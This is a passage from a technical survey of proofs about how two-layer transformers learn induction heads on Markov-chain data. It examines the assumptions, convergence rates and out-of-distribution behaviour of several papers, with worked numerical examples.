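| Just below 0.5 | 1/6 | 1.6% | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 53% | 0.0042 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 94% | 0.0004 |

The theorem therefore covers any transition matrix with no zero entries, for some γ. But γ affects the length the theorem requires and the value of β at which training stops, as well as the rate, so it has to be chosen before training.

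It is surprising that two matrices suffice, because a model that retrieves memorized matrices would predict this training data better than counting does, as in the earlier two-token example. Here each forward step multiplies the odds for the first matrix by 3, and each backward step divides them by 3. After 30 transitions, forward steps lead by 10 on average, which makes the odds about 59,000 to 1. From then on, the retrieving model can predict from the stored row with almost no error, while counting still has an excess loss of roughly 1/N nats after N visits to the current token, or about 0.03 nats after 100 tokens.

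Such a model would fail on a third matrix that repeats its token with probability 2/3 and moves to each of the other two with probability 1/6. Forward and backward steps are equally common under this matrix, but by chance one direction soon leads by several steps. The model then assigns high probability to one of its stored matrices and predicts a repeat with probability 1/3. Its excess loss is 0.28 nats, higher than the 0.23 nats of a uniform guess. On a long sequence, an induction head with β = 5 predicts a repeat with probability 0.66, very close to the true 2/3.

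The reduced model can only average tokens from the context, so it cannot output a stored row, and on long sequences it cannot imitate retrieval either. If the first layer copies parents, the prediction on a long chain is a weighted average of the rows of the true matrix, with weights set by A₂ and the token frequencies. The three rows of the example matrix are linearly independent, so the average equals the correct row only if that row has all the weight. The setting of A₂ that achieves this also gives the correct row for any other matrix in the family. In this architecture, the model can therefore learn to predict one training matrix well only by counting transitions in the context.

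### Matrices with zeros

For any γ, the theorem does not cover a transition matrix with a zero entry. This excludes one of the two examples that Nichani and colleagues use to introduce the task. In that example, the context lists inputs x and their outputs g(x) under a hidden function g, and the model must give the output for a new input. The transition matrix contains only zeros and ones, so the proofs cover only noisy versions of the example.

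Whether a zero in the transition matrix does harm depends on where it is. In the cycle A → B → C → A, each token always has the same successor and makes up a third of a long sequence. An induction head predicts this chain correctly, apart from a small error due to the weight it puts on non-matching positions. So the floor, though sufficient for accuracy, is not necessary.

The model can fail when the transition matrix has two separate cycles, one alternating between A and B and the other between C and D. A sequence that starts with A never leaves A and B, but the last token is uniformly random, so half the time it is C or D. If it is C, no earlier position has C as its parent, so every position gets nearly the same score. The model then assigns probability of about 1/2 each to A and B, and zero to the correct answer, D. The loss adds a constant ε to each forecast, which the proof sets to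 T_eff^(−1/2). At 10,000 positions, the loss on this input is therefore about 4.6 nats, compared with 1.4 for a uniform guess among the four tokens. A longer sequence wouldn't help a circuit that only counts transitions, because the context contains none out of C.

Small positive entries reduce the problem but don't remove it at moderate sequence lengths. If the zeros in this matrix become 0.001 and the large entries drop to 0.997, the chain leaves its current pair of tokens with probability 0.002 per step. In a sequence of 100 tokens, it stays within its first pair 82% of the time, so in 41% of sequences the last token belongs to a pair that the context never visited. The new matrix satisfies the theorem's assumptions with γ = 0.004, which makes the exponent γ/24 equal to 1/6,000. The slow rate here reflects a real difficulty, because the sequence must be long enough to visit both pairs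 many times.

### A changed dependency structure

The model gets information about a new transition matrix from the context, but the table A₁ stays the same when the dependency structure changes, so Theorem 2 covers only the structure used in training.

Suppose the lag-2 chain in the earlier example has a vocabulary of two tokens, and each token repeats the one two steps back with probability 0.9. A model trained on plain chains, which have lag 1, gives each token a probability of about 0.5 however long the sequence, while the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Its excess loss is 0.37 nats, the same as from guessing uniformly.

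Other changes do less damage, and the direction of the change matters. Here are the forecasts for long sequences and large β, calculated directly, in cases where the true probability is 0.9:

| Training structure | Test structure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chain with lag 1 | Chain with lag 1 | 0.9 |
| Chain with lag 1 | Chain with lag 2 | 0.5 |
| Chain with lag 1 | Question-answer pairs | 0.7 |
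| Question-answer pairs | Chain with lag 1 | 0.9 |

A model trained on the chain copies the left neighbour to every position. In a list of question-answer pairs, this correctly links each answer to its question, but it also links each question to the unrelated answer before it. Half of the positions that seem to match are therefore questions, whose tokens follow the overall frequencies. The forecast is 0.7, the average of 0.9 for the answers and 0.5 for the questions.

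A model trained on the pairs copies the left neighbour only to the even positions. On a plain chain, the left neighbour is still the parent at those positions. The odd positions get an average of all earlier tokens and therefore a middling score, so true matches outweigh them when β is large. The model uses half of the available transitions, which are enough.

So a new dependency structure does not always break the circuit. The outcome depends on whether the positions that the trained first layer treats as matches are informative about the next token. The theorem cannot be used to predict this, because its proof compares the first layer only with the parents in the training structure.

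### Choosing the lag from the context

If a fixed lag in the weights is the weak point, a model might instead infer the lag from each sequence. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies this approach using a task in which each sequence has its own lag k, drawn uniformly from a known set, and each token depends only on the token k steps back. The transition matrix P is the same for all sequences, whereas in the work of Nichani and colleagues the matrix changes and the structure is fixed.

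The best possible forecast here weighs the candidate lags by how probable each one is given the sequence, and for long sequences it settles on the lag with the highest likelihood. D'Angelo and colleagues build a three-layer attention-only transformer that approximates this procedure, for any set of consecutive lags:

1. The first layer scores each candidate lag at each position. For the token at position i and a lag k, it computes the probability under P of reaching that token from the one k steps back, and divides by the sum over all candidate lags.
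2. The second layer collects these scores from the whole sequence. It has one head per lag in the set, and each head reads a different, non-overlapping selection of positions so that scores for different lags don't mix.
3. The third layer averages the scores for each lag, multiplies the averages by a number β and passes them through a softmax. It then copies the token that would be the parent of the next token under the winning lag, and the output layer looks up that token's row in P.

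This circuit is called a selective induction head. A version with a single head in the second layer also works, but it uses only about 1/K of the observed transitions when there are K candidate lags.

To see how the circuit selects a lag, suppose there are two tokens, the possible lags are 1 and 2, and P repeats a token with probability 0.9. If the true lag is 2, the average score is 0.66 for lag 2 and 0.34 for lag 1, so the choice is easy. If the true lag is 1, the averages are closer, at 0.532 for lag 1 and 0.468 for lag 2, because the chain often repeats twice in a row, which makes the token two steps back informative as well. Over a sequence of 128 tokens, the difference of 0.064 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the circuit will usually pick the right lag but sometimes the wrong one.

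D'Angelo and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist. The circuit selects the true lag in long sequences if that lag has the highest expected score. They prove that it does only in simpler cases, including the case of two lags. They leave the complete proof to future work and instead give numerical checks for ten tokens. The abstract describes convergence to the maximum-likelihood solution as proven, but the introduction limits the claim to certain cases.

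D'Angelo and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on fresh sequences of length 128. Both disentangled and standard versions matched the performance of the hand-built transformer and developed similar attention patterns, while two-layer attention-only models could not solve the task. They do not prove a counterpart to Theorem 1 showing that gradient descent reaches the hand-built weights, so the evidence for step 1 of a guarantee, which locates the trained weights, is experimental.

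The selective head is also limited to choosing among candidate lags fixed in its weights. If the circuit from the two-token example receives a sequence with lag 3, lags 1 and 2 score the same on average, because the tokens at those lags don't help predict the next one. With a large β, the circuit still selects one of the two lags and predicts a repeat of the token there with probability 0.9. That token is wrong half the time, and the average excess loss is 0.88 nats, more than twice the excess loss from assigning each token probability 0.5.

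The weights also encode the transition matrix, in both the first layer's scores and the output layer. Suppose the test chain has lag 2, which the circuit saw in training, but repeats with probability 0.1. The scores now favour lag 1, and the circuit predicts a repeat of the last token with probability 0.9. The average excess loss is again 0.88 nats. An ordinary induction head trained on lag-2 chains would handle this matrix well, because it estimates the transition probabilities from the context.

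A model could handle changes in both the lag and the transition matrix by matching the whole recent context, up to the largest lag. A chain with lag k is a special case of a process in which each token depends on all of the previous k tokens, so the model could estimate next-token probabilities without knowing either the lag or the matrix. However, D'Angelo and colleagues point out that the number of observations this requires grows like S^(k+1), where S is the number of possible tokens and k is the largest lag. With ten possible tokens and lags up to 3, that is on the order of 10,000 observations, whereas their training sequences contain 128 tokens.

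## Chains with several parents: what is proved about n-gram induction heads

Matching the whole recent context needs a lot of data, because most long contexts rarely recur. A model could match only a few of the earlier tokens, if training can find which ones to use. Chen and colleagues prove that training selects such a set in one setting, and they give a formula for that set. They prove no theorem about inputs outside the training distribution. The model's behaviour on new transition matrices has to be derived from the trained weights, and it depends on which earlier tokens the training prior led the model to select.

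### The data and the model

In these chains, each token depends on n parent tokens at fixed distances back, called lags, which are the same in every sequence. With lags 1 and 2 and three possible tokens, the transition matrix has nine rows, one for each pair of parent tokens. Each sequence has its own matrix, drawn from the training prior. The model takes L tokens as input and predicts the next one.

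The first attention layer has M heads, and each takes a weighted average of the M tokens before a position. Each head's weights are a softmax over M trainable numbers, one per lag. A position never attends to itself, so the first layer cannot fail by copying each token onto itself. This is one reason the theorem doesn't need the constant-mean condition of Nichani and colleagues.

A feed-forward layer then decides which of the copied tokens count towards a match. Let v_l^(h) be the output of head h at position l. The score of position l as a match for the position to be predicted, L + 1, is

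s_l = Σ_R p_R ∏_{h∈R} ⟨v_l^(h), v_{L+1}^(h)⟩.

The sum runs over all sets R of at most D heads. Each set has one trainable weight c_R, and p_R = c_R² / Σ c² is its share of the total squared weight. If head h copies exactly the token h steps back, the product is 1 when the tokens h steps before the two positions match for every h in R, and 0 otherwise. With M = 3 heads and D = 2, there are seven sets, including the empty one.

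For three tokens, this layer's output consists of 37 fixed products of the copied vectors' entries, and training only adjusts how much each set of products contributes. A standard feed-forward layer would have to learn the products too.

The second attention layer averages the tokens with weights softmax(a·s), where s is the vector of scores and a is the attention strength. If one set R* has all the weight and a is very large, the forecast is the average of the tokens at positions that agree with the current context at every lag in R*, or of all tokens if no position agrees. Chen and colleagues call this a generalized induction head. The ordinary induction head is the case R* = {1}.

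### How training scores a set of lags

Training selects the set with the highest value of

Ĩ(R) = E[ Σ_u μ(u)² ( Σ_s μ(s | u)² / μ(s) − 1 ) ].

Here u runs over the possible tokens at the lags in R, μ gives long-run frequencies under one transition matrix, and E averages over the training prior. With μ(u) in place of μ(u)², the score would be the ordinary chi-squared mutual information between the next token and the tokens at those lags. The extra factor μ(u) is the probability that a random earlier position has the same tokens u. A set of lags whose contexts rarely recur therefore scores low even if it is very informative about the next token.

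If all contexts are equally likely, a set of |R| lags recurs with probability d^(−|R|), where d is the number of possible tokens, and

log Ĩ(R) = log I(R) − |R| log d,

where I(R) is the ordinary information. Every extra lag costs log d. (Chen and colleagues say that if windows as long as the largest parent lag are uniform, longer windows are too. That cannot be right, since the next token would then be independent of its parents. The formula holds for sets that fit within the shorter window.)

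Suppose there are three tokens, and the two parents together carry information 0.9 while the better one alone carries 0.4. The pair scores 0.9/9 = 0.1 and the better parent alone scores 0.4/3 = 0.133, so training keeps that parent and drops the other.

A transition matrix with roughly these values is easy to construct. Let the next token repeat the token two steps back with probability 0.87 if the previous token is A or B, and with probability 0.15 if it is C. The other two tokens share the remaining probability equally. A direct calculation gives:

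| Lags matched | Information | Chance that a context recurs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1/3 | 0.132 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.91 | 1/9 | 0.102 |

The resulting model assigns probability 0.63 to a repeat of the token two steps back, whatever the previous token is. This is the average of 0.87, 0.87 and 0.15. Even on the training distribution, it adds 0.26 nats of loss, and longer sequences don't reduce this excess.

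Chen and colleagues present the penalty as a balance between a more informative context and the difficulty of estimating from few matches. That trade-off exists, but the criterion Ĩ doesn't reflect it, because Ĩ doesn't depend on the sequence length L. With 100 tokens, each pair of parents has occurred about 11 times, so counting on both lags would have an excess loss of roughly 0.09 nats. With a million tokens, the excess loss would be negligible. The criterion favours the single lag in both cases.

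The paper notes that the selected lag need not be a parent. Suppose there are two tokens, 0 and 1, and the next token is the sum of the last two, modulo 2, with probability 0.9. Without noise, the sequence 0, 1, 1 would repeat forever, so even with noise the next token matches the one three steps back with probability 0.82. The parents together have information 0.64 and a score of 0.16, while lag 3 alone has information 0.41 and a score of 0.205. If the window reaches back three steps, training therefore selects lag 3 and neither parent.

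The paper gives two cases where the selected set is exactly the set of parents. In the first, there is only one parent, as in the work of Nichani and colleagues. In the second, the designer knows n in advance and allows only sets of that size, so all of them get the same penalty and the parents rank first by the data processing inequality. In the uniform case, the selected set never has more than n members.

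### What training starts from

Theorem 3.6 applies when the three groups of weights are trained one after another with gradient flow on the population loss. Every entry of the transition matrices must be at least some γ > 0 (here γ is the floor itself, not the floor times the vocabulary size), and the influence of past states must decay at a minimum rate set by a constant λ < 1. One set of lags must also score strictly higher than all others, and Δ denotes its lead.

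The initialization already assigns each head to a lag. Head h starts with a larger weight on lag h than on any other lag, and the theorem sets the size of the gap:

Δw ≥ log(M − 1) − log[ (1 + Δ/(14 Ĩ(R*)))^(1/(2M)) − 1 ].

Since Δ can't exceed Ĩ(R*), a direct calculation for M = 3 shows that this gap is at least 5.2, so every head puts at least 98.9% of its weight on its own lag before training begins. In the ternary example, where the lead is only 0.030, that weight is 99.7%. Training therefore sharpens copying that is already present in the first layer. In the theorem of Nichani and colleagues, by contrast, the first layer starts out uniform and must learn which position is the parent.

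Training still has to discover which of the copied tokens to use. Because a is at most of order L^(−3/2), the second layer starts out almost uniform.

### The three stages

In the first stage, only the set weights c_R change. Because a is tiny, the forecast is close to the overall token frequencies. Raising c_R moves a little attention to positions that match at the lags in R, which lowers the loss if the tokens there agree with the next token more often than the frequencies predict. Averaged over pairs of positions, this benefit is Ĩ(R), and the weights follow

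d/dt log(c²_{R*} / c²_R) ≈ (4a/C)(Ĩ(R*) − Ĩ(R)),

where C = Σ c² stays constant. The share of every other set shrinks exponentially relative to R*. After a time of order C log L/(aΔ), the sets other than R* together have at most 1/L of the weight.

The second stage trains only the first layer's position weights. For each head h in R*, the theorem shows that the weight on lag h keeps growing relative to every other lag i. The argument resembles the one for a single parent. Replacing h by i in R* gives a set whose score is lower by at least Δ, and the gradient for lag i is at most the average of the two sets' scores, up to a small error. As the attention on the wrong lags shrinks, their gradient shrinks too, so the remaining error falls only like 1/t. Reducing it to 1/L takes time of order L/(aΔ). Heads outside R* get almost no gradient and stay close to their initial values.

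By this point the schedule has frozen the set weights, so the choice of lags is final. In the ternary example, the architecture can match both lags, which would give a lower loss on long sequences, but the last two stages cannot restore the dropped parent.

The last stage trains only a, which grows quickly at first, at a rate proportional to e^a, and then slows sharply. The theorem as printed gives the later rate as 1/a, which would make a grow like the square root of time, but the proof in the appendix derives e^(−2a), so a grows like half the logarithm of time. The appendix rate matches the paper's description of this stage as logarithmically slow and the rate that Nichani and colleagues found for their attention strength.

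The proof follows a only up to (log L)/8, because errors from finite sequences limit the argument, as they did for Nichani and colleagues.

The rates are exponential, then polynomial, then logarithmic. Chen and colleagues argue that the same order should therefore appear when all weights train together, and they report an experiment with joint training, but the theorem covers only the staged schedule.

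### How close the trained model comes

A separate lemma shows that, with probability 1 − O(1/L) over the sequence, the trained model's forecast differs from that of the ideal generalized induction head by O(L^(−a/log L)) in total. At a = (log L)/8, the bound is O(L^(−1/8)).

The eighth root makes convergence slow. Take two ternary parents with all nine contexts equally likely, and suppose training has selected both. One position in nine then matches the current context, and the formula for the weight on non-matching positions from the previous section gives:

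| Sequence length L | 100 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^a at a = (log L)/8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Weight on non-matching positions | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

At 100 tokens, the model the theorem describes still mostly predicts overall token frequencies. Even at 100 million tokens, more than 40% of its prediction comes from positions with the wrong context.

The theorem also requires L to be large enough, a much stricter condition than the table suggests. For the ternary example, where the smallest entry is 0.065, the last stage needs L to be at least about 6 × 10⁴⁰ tokens, even with every hidden constant set to 1 and the most favourable mixing speed. Like Theorem 1 of Nichani and colleagues, the result identifies the mechanism but doesn't give a usable error estimate.

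The evidence for shorter sequences is a simulation with M = 3, D = 2, L = 100 and parents at lags 1 and 2. Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 chains, used 9,000 for training, and trained the set weights for 2,000 epochs, the position weights for 50,000 and the attention strength a for 5,000. The set {1, 2} became dominant almost immediately. Heads 1 and 2 came to copy their lags exactly, and head 3 stayed near its starting point. The attention strength showed the predicted fast and slow phases. Training did not stop when a reached (log 100)/8, which is only 0.58, and a was still rising at the end.

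The simulation departs from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. Each head starts with about 91% of its weight on its own lag, less than the theorem requires. The rows of the matrices come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.01, which produces nearly deterministic transitions. By direct calculation, about 42% of the entries are below 10⁻²⁰, so no useful floor γ exists. The paper is also inconsistent about the vocabulary size, which is two tokens in the description accompanying the theorem and three in the figure caption and experimental section. The run still suggests that the mechanism can work when the theorem's assumptions fail, at least for one dependency structure.

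### What follows for new transition matrices

The lemma covers every matrix in the support of the training prior, including those that are rare in training. Its proof uses the prior only through the floor γ and the mixing constant λ. The same argument therefore works for a new matrix that satisfies both, although Chen and colleagues don't state this extension.

But the lemma bounds the distance to the generalized induction head, not to the true probabilities. On a long sequence, that head's prediction converges to the probability of the next token given the tokens at the selected lags, whatever matrix produced the sequence. This matches the true probability only if the tokens at those lags contain all the information relevant to predicting the next token under the new matrix.

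In the earlier ternary example, training kept only lag 2. Suppose the tokens are 0, 1 and 2, and the test matrix gives probability 0.9 to the sum of the last two tokens modulo 3 and 0.05 to each other token. The parents are still at lags 1 and 2, and the entries are well away from zero. But the token two steps back alone carries no information about the next one, so the forecast tends to 1/3 for every token. The excess loss is 0.70 nats, the same as for a uniform guess, and a longer context doesn't reduce it.

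This failure can also occur within the training distribution. If matrices with the sum rule generate 15% of the training sequences and the original matrix generates the rest, lag 2 alone still scores 0.112 against 0.110 for the pair, so training would still drop lag 1 and the model would give uniform forecasts on the 15%.

Nichani and colleagues prove that once the training prior meets their conditions, their model can handle any matrix above the floor, because a single parent is always the best set. But with several parents, the training prior also determines which new matrices the model can handle.

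These are the limits for long sequences and a large attention strength, by direct calculation, when the true probability of the likeliest token is 0.9:

| Lags selected in training | Test sequences | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Sum rule, three tokens | 0.9 |
| 1 and 2 | Chain with lag 2, three tokens | 0.9 |
| 1 and 2 | Chain with lag 3, three tokens | 0.33 |
| 2 | Sum rule, three tokens | 0.33 |
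| 3 | Chain with lag 2, two tokens | 0.5 |

In the second row, the dependency structure changes and the model still works. The reduced model of Nichani and colleagues, trained on plain chains, fails on a chain with lag 2. A head that matches lags 1 and 2 handles both kinds of chain, but it needs more data because it splits its observations over nine contexts instead of three. This head fails when the parent moves to lag 3.

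The last row comes from the two-token example in which lag 3 displaced both parents. The test chain repeats the token two steps back with probability 0.9. The chain has an ordinary transition matrix over the original parents, but its tokens three steps apart are independent, so the forecast gives each token probability 1/2.

### When the heads start out alike

Chen and colleagues assign heads to lags in advance. This avoids the problem that heads with identical initial weights receive identical gradients and so can't divide the lags among themselves. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies what happens when heads start out nearly alike.

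Their data also have several parents, but the task is simpler than the in-context one. The next token has the distribution

softmax( Σ_k A_k Σ_{i∈I(k)} α_i x_{t−i} ),

where the sets I(k) divide the last w lags into groups, the α_i are averaging weights within a group, and each matrix A_k turns a group's average token into scores for the next token. Larger matrices matter more. All sequences share the same A_k, so the model can store them in its weights, and a single attention layer is enough.

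The main experiment uses twelve lags in three groups of four and a transformer with three heads. Early in training, all heads attend to the most important group. Later, one head moves to the second group while the other two stay, and eventually each head has its own group. To check whether the predictions changed in the same stages, Yüksel and colleagues trained other models that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of each of these models in turn.

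The sequence depends on how the heads start and how important each group is. When the heads started exactly alike, the model learned only the first group and stopped. When all three groups were equally important, it learned one group first and then the other two together. Chen and colleagues' initialization removes the phase in which heads compete, so their theorem does not show whether a network without a built-in assignment would get through that phase.

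Yüksel and colleagues study that phase in a substitute problem, with regression on independent inputs in place of token prediction. They consider gradient flow on the population loss, which reduces to a known type of tensor factorization. They give sufficient conditions under which nearly identical heads first converge on the dominant pattern, and analyse how one head then shifts to the next pattern while the others compensate. Because the inputs are independent, these results don't apply directly to Markov chains.

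None of these results cover transition matrices unseen in training, because training does not require the model to estimate them from the context. For example, suppose a chain has three tokens, a single parent at lag 1, and A₁ equal to 4 times the identity matrix, so that each token repeats with probability 0.965. If the test data instead use 4 times a matrix that sends A to B, B to C and C to A, a model that has stored the training matrix still predicts a repeat with probability 0.965. Its excess loss is 3.8 nats, about four times that of a uniform guess.

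One result bears on out-of-distribution behaviour. With smaller training sets, the model goes through fewer stages before its validation loss starts to rise. With 600 samples, it attended mostly to the first two groups and gave little weight to the third. So both the training distribution and the amount of training data can determine which lags a model uses, and a model that stopped early would miss any dependence on the remaining lags in a test process.

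### Giving credit for partial matches

The generalized induction head treats a position that agrees at one of two selected lags the same as a position that agrees at neither. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* contains a construction that gives partial credit. Its two-layer transformer has one first-layer head per lag, up to the order k of the chain, and a separate strength β_i for each. On every input sequence, its forecast is

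f(s′) = ( e^κ/d + Σ_R e^(β(R)) N_R(s′) ) / ( e^κ + Σ_R e^(β(R)) N_R ).

N_R is the number of earlier positions that agree with the current context at exactly the lags in R, N_R(s′) is the number of those positions followed by the token s′, and β(R) is the sum of the strengths for the lags in R. The terms with κ come from a special token at the start of the sequence, which the second layer can attend to in any context. Without that token, these terms vanish.

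In the earlier example A B C A B A C A B A, counting exact matches of the context B A gives C a probability of 1. Here is the same forecast with partial credit and e^(β₁) = e^(β₂) = 10, computed directly:

| Agreement with the context B A | Weight per position | Tokens that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Both lags | 100 | C |
| Lag 1 only | 10 | B, B |
| Lag 2 only | 10 | A |
| Neither | 1 | C, A, A, A |

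The weights add up to 134, and the forecast is 0.75 for C, 0.15 for B and 0.10 for A. The start token smooths the forecast differently. If the β_i are large and κ exceeds their sum by log d, the start token adds one to every count, and the forecast becomes 1/2 for C and 1/4 each for A and B.

Which kind of smoothing helps depends on the training prior, and the paper uses two. Under the first, the rows of the transition matrix are independent, so a partial match provides no information about the row being estimated, and adding a constant to each count is optimal. Under the second, rows that share their most recent tokens are similar, so shorter contexts are useful evidence. Trained transformers with a start token matched the optimal predictor under the first prior and combined both kinds of smoothing under the second. Without the start token, they relied on partial matches.

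The formula holds for every input sequence and therefore for every unseen transition matrix. But the paper proves only that suitable weights exist, and the evidence that training finds them is experimental. The architecture of Chen and colleagues can represent the same partial credit for two lags by giving the sets {1} and {2} half the weight each, but their theorem shows that the staged schedule ends with all the weight on one set.

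Smoothing fitted to the training prior can also be wrong for new matrices. The constant added by the start token matters less as the counts grow, but partial matches keep their share of the weight at any length, as long as the β_i stay fixed. On long sequences from the sum rule with three tokens, strengths of e^(β₁) = e^(β₂) = 10 give a forecast of 0.65 for the token whose true probability is 0.9. That is much better than the 0.33 from a head that has dropped a parent, but more context doesn't reduce the remaining error.

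## One head per layer: any order can be represented, first order is learned

The circuits for longer contexts in the previous section use a separate first-layer head for each lag. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that, for every k, a transformer with two attention layers and only one head in each can compute the conditional k-gram model, which predicts the next token from the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last k tokens. The paper also proves that gradient descent finds an induction head in a simplified version of this network, but this proof covers only first-order chains, where k = 1.

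### Packing k tokens into one vector

A head that averages the last k tokens with equal weights loses their order, so the contexts A B and B A look the same. The construction avoids this by tripling the weight with each step back. For the k tokens before position i, the first layer computes

v_i = Σ_{j=1..k} 3^(j−1) e(x_{i−j}) / C, with C = (3^k − 1)/2,

where e(x) is the one-hot vector of token x. The code for the current context, which includes the last token x_T, has the same form:

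u_T = Σ_{j=0..k−1} 3^j e(x_{T−j}) / C.

Each entry of such a vector is 1/C times a sum of distinct powers of 3, and this sum determines how many steps back each occurrence of the token is. Different contexts therefore have different codes.

The second layer scores position i by κ times the cosine similarity of v_i and u_T (their dot product after scaling both to length 1). The similarity is 1 for identical contexts and lower for all others. As κ grows, the layer's output approaches an average of only the tokens that followed exact matches, which gives the k-gram model.

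In the ten-token example A B C A B A C A B A with k = 2, the current context is B A. The last token, A, gets weight 1/4 and the B before it gets 3/4. The context before position 4 is B C, with weight 3/4 on B and 1/4 on C. The dot product of the two codes is 9/16 and each has length √10/4, so their similarity is 0.9. A direct calculation for all the contexts gives:

| Earlier context | Code (A, B, C) | Similarity to B A | Tokens that followed |
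|---|---|---|---|
| B A | (1/4, 3/4, 0) | 1 | C |
| B C | (0, 3/4, 1/4) | 0.9 | A |
| A B | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | 0.6 | C, A, A |
| A C | (3/4, 0, 1/4) | 0.3 | A |
| C A | (1/4, 0, 3/4) | 0.1 | B, B |

With κ = 50, the forecast for C is 0.99, close to the exact count. With κ = 10 it is 0.72, and A gets nearly all the rest because of the near match B C. So at moderate κ, this head gives weight to partial matches mainly when they share the older token. Under the second training prior in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, rows that share their most recent tokens are similar, so the useful partial matches are those that share the most recent tokens.

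Near matches also become harder to separate as k grows. The hardest pair is a context of k copies of A and the same context with B as its newest token. The last column below gives the κ at which one such near match gets 1% of the weight of a true match (direct calculation):

| k | Gap in similarity | κ required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.0035 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 0.000035 | 130,000 |

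The gap shrinks at least ninefold with each extra token. A circuit with one head per lag avoids this because it adds up a separate score for each lag, and a strength of 4.6 per lag is enough for any k. The single head uses fewer parameters, though. For three tokens, 100 positions and k = 3, the paper's formulas give 6,132 parameters, against 211,871 for the k-head construction of Nichani and colleagues. The single-head count does not grow with k, but the required precision does. An error of order 1/T requires on the order of log T + k bits per parameter.

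### Doing without the second head

The paper's warm-up construction has two heads in the first layer. One computes u at every position and the other computes v, and the second layer compares u at the last position with v at each earlier one. The one-head version computes only v and rebuilds u in the feed-forward layers between the two attention layers:

1. In v_n, the oldest token x_{n−k} has weight 3^(k−1)/C, and all the newer ones together have (3^(k−1) − 1)/(2C), which is less than half as much. The first feed-forward layer subtracts this smaller number from every entry and sets negative results to zero. Only the entry for the oldest token survives, and layer normalization, which here rescales a vector to length 1, turns that entry into 1.
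2. The next layer computes u_n = 3v_n + e(x_n)/C − 3^k e(x_{n−k})/C. Multiplying by 3 moves every token one step further back, and the other two terms add the current token and drop the oldest.

At position 10 of the example, v is (3/4, 1/4, 0) because the two tokens before it are A and B. Subtracting 1/4 leaves a positive entry only for A, which is indeed the token at position 8. The second step gives A a weight of 9/4 + 1/4 − 9/4 = 1/4 and B a weight of 3/4, the code for B A. (The weight matrix printed in the appendix has 3/C where this formula has 3. The derivation beside it works only with 3.)

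*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) gave the best earlier construction for arbitrary k with one head per layer, which used three layers. The paper also proves that, under an assumption about attention patterns, a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers needs a number of first-layer heads proportional to k. The two-layer, one-head construction doesn't contradict this bound because it uses feed-forward layers.

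### Good weights and the weights that training finds

The same hand-built weights work for every transition matrix. With a very large κ, the network returns the k-gram counts on any sequence in which the current context has occurred before, whatever process produced the sequence. On long sequences, those counts are accurate for chains of order k or lower, even if the transition matrix contains zeros. This result about unfamiliar inputs is stronger than any of the training theorems.

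The representation theorem also describes constructed weights, not trained ones. For k = 1, the same architecture can have very different weights. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input along with its output, carry the current token's vector to the output layer, so the output matrix can store a transition matrix and look up the right row. Such weights can fit the training data as well as counting does and still fail on new matrices, as the retrieving networks of Park and colleagues did. The theorem is true whichever weights training finds, so it can't predict how the trained network handles a new matrix.

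### What the simplified variant learns

The learning result concerns first-order chains and a variant with far fewer trainable weights. The first layer has one trainable score p_j for each distance j, starting with the current token at j = 0. The second layer has a single trainable attention strength a₂. All other weights have preset values suited to first-order data, so the feed-forward layers output the correct u from the start. This is easy for k = 1 because u is then the current token.

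After these simplifications, the forecast is the formula of Nichani and colleagues, with A₁ restricted to one score per distance and A₂ to a₂ times the identity. They had to prove that A₂ keeps this form during training, whereas here A₂ has it by design. The powers of 3 and the rebuilding of u are not used when k = 1, so the learning result does not test the parts that make the representation result new.

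Training starts with every p_j at zero and a tiny a₂. Gradient descent first trains the distance scores without layer normalization, then freezes them and trains a₂ with normalization restored. If the training prior meets the four conditions in the theorem of Nichani and colleagues, the first layer settles on distance one, for the same reason as in that theorem.

The analysis of the second stage assumes that after the first stage, each position copies the previous token exactly. But after a finite number of steps, a little weight remains on other positions. The appendix bounds the time until the previous token has a weight of 1 − α, for any α > 0, and Nichani and colleagues bound the effect of such leftover weight in their own model. The gap therefore looks easy to close, though the paper doesn't include the argument.

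From there, the paper relies on the equivalence of the two models. It restates the lemma that a₂ gets a positive push and refers to Nichani and colleagues for the proof of the loss bound, which is Theorem 4 in the main text. The bound is the same as in Nichani and colleagues' Theorem 1, with T + 1 in place of T_eff. The paper concludes that a₂ increases indefinitely, but the lemma applies only to the range of strengths that the original proof covers, so the rate is no faster than in that proof.

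### Is Theorem 8 an out-of-distribution result?

Theorem 8, in the appendix, goes beyond the training distribution. It extends Nichani and colleagues' theorem on new matrices to this variant, with the same error bound for any first-order transition matrix whose entries are all at least γ/S.

As printed, the theorem can't be true, because it doesn't limit its bound to hold only with some probability over the sequence. A chain whose transition probabilities are all positive produces the sequence A A A … A with some small probability. The model then predicts A with probability 1, while the true probability of A is at most 1 − γ(S − 1)/S. The original theorem's bound holds with probability at least 0.99 over the sequence. Theorem 8, whose proof the paper leaves to Nichani and colleagues, needs the same qualification.

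With that repair, the theorem covers the simplified variant on plain chains, where each token depends on the previous one. Compared with the original theorem, it adds a first layer that shares its scores across positions and drops all other dependency structures. The paper uses both n and T for the sequence length, and the borrowed proof applies at the training length.

The training guarantee doesn't cover second-order chains. In the two-token chain from the previous section, the next token is the sum of the last two, modulo 2, with probability 0.9. The last token alone carries no information about the next one, so on long sequences the learned circuit predicts each token with probability 0.5, and its excess loss is 0.37 nats. With the hand-built weights for k = 2, the predictions would converge to the correct 0.9 and 0.1, but the paper has no proof that training reaches those weights.

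### The partial result for higher orders

An appendix makes some progress on this, using the two-head construction. One first-layer head is optimal from the start, and training changes only the distance scores of the other. The second layer's strength is fixed at a very small value during training, then set to infinity by hand.

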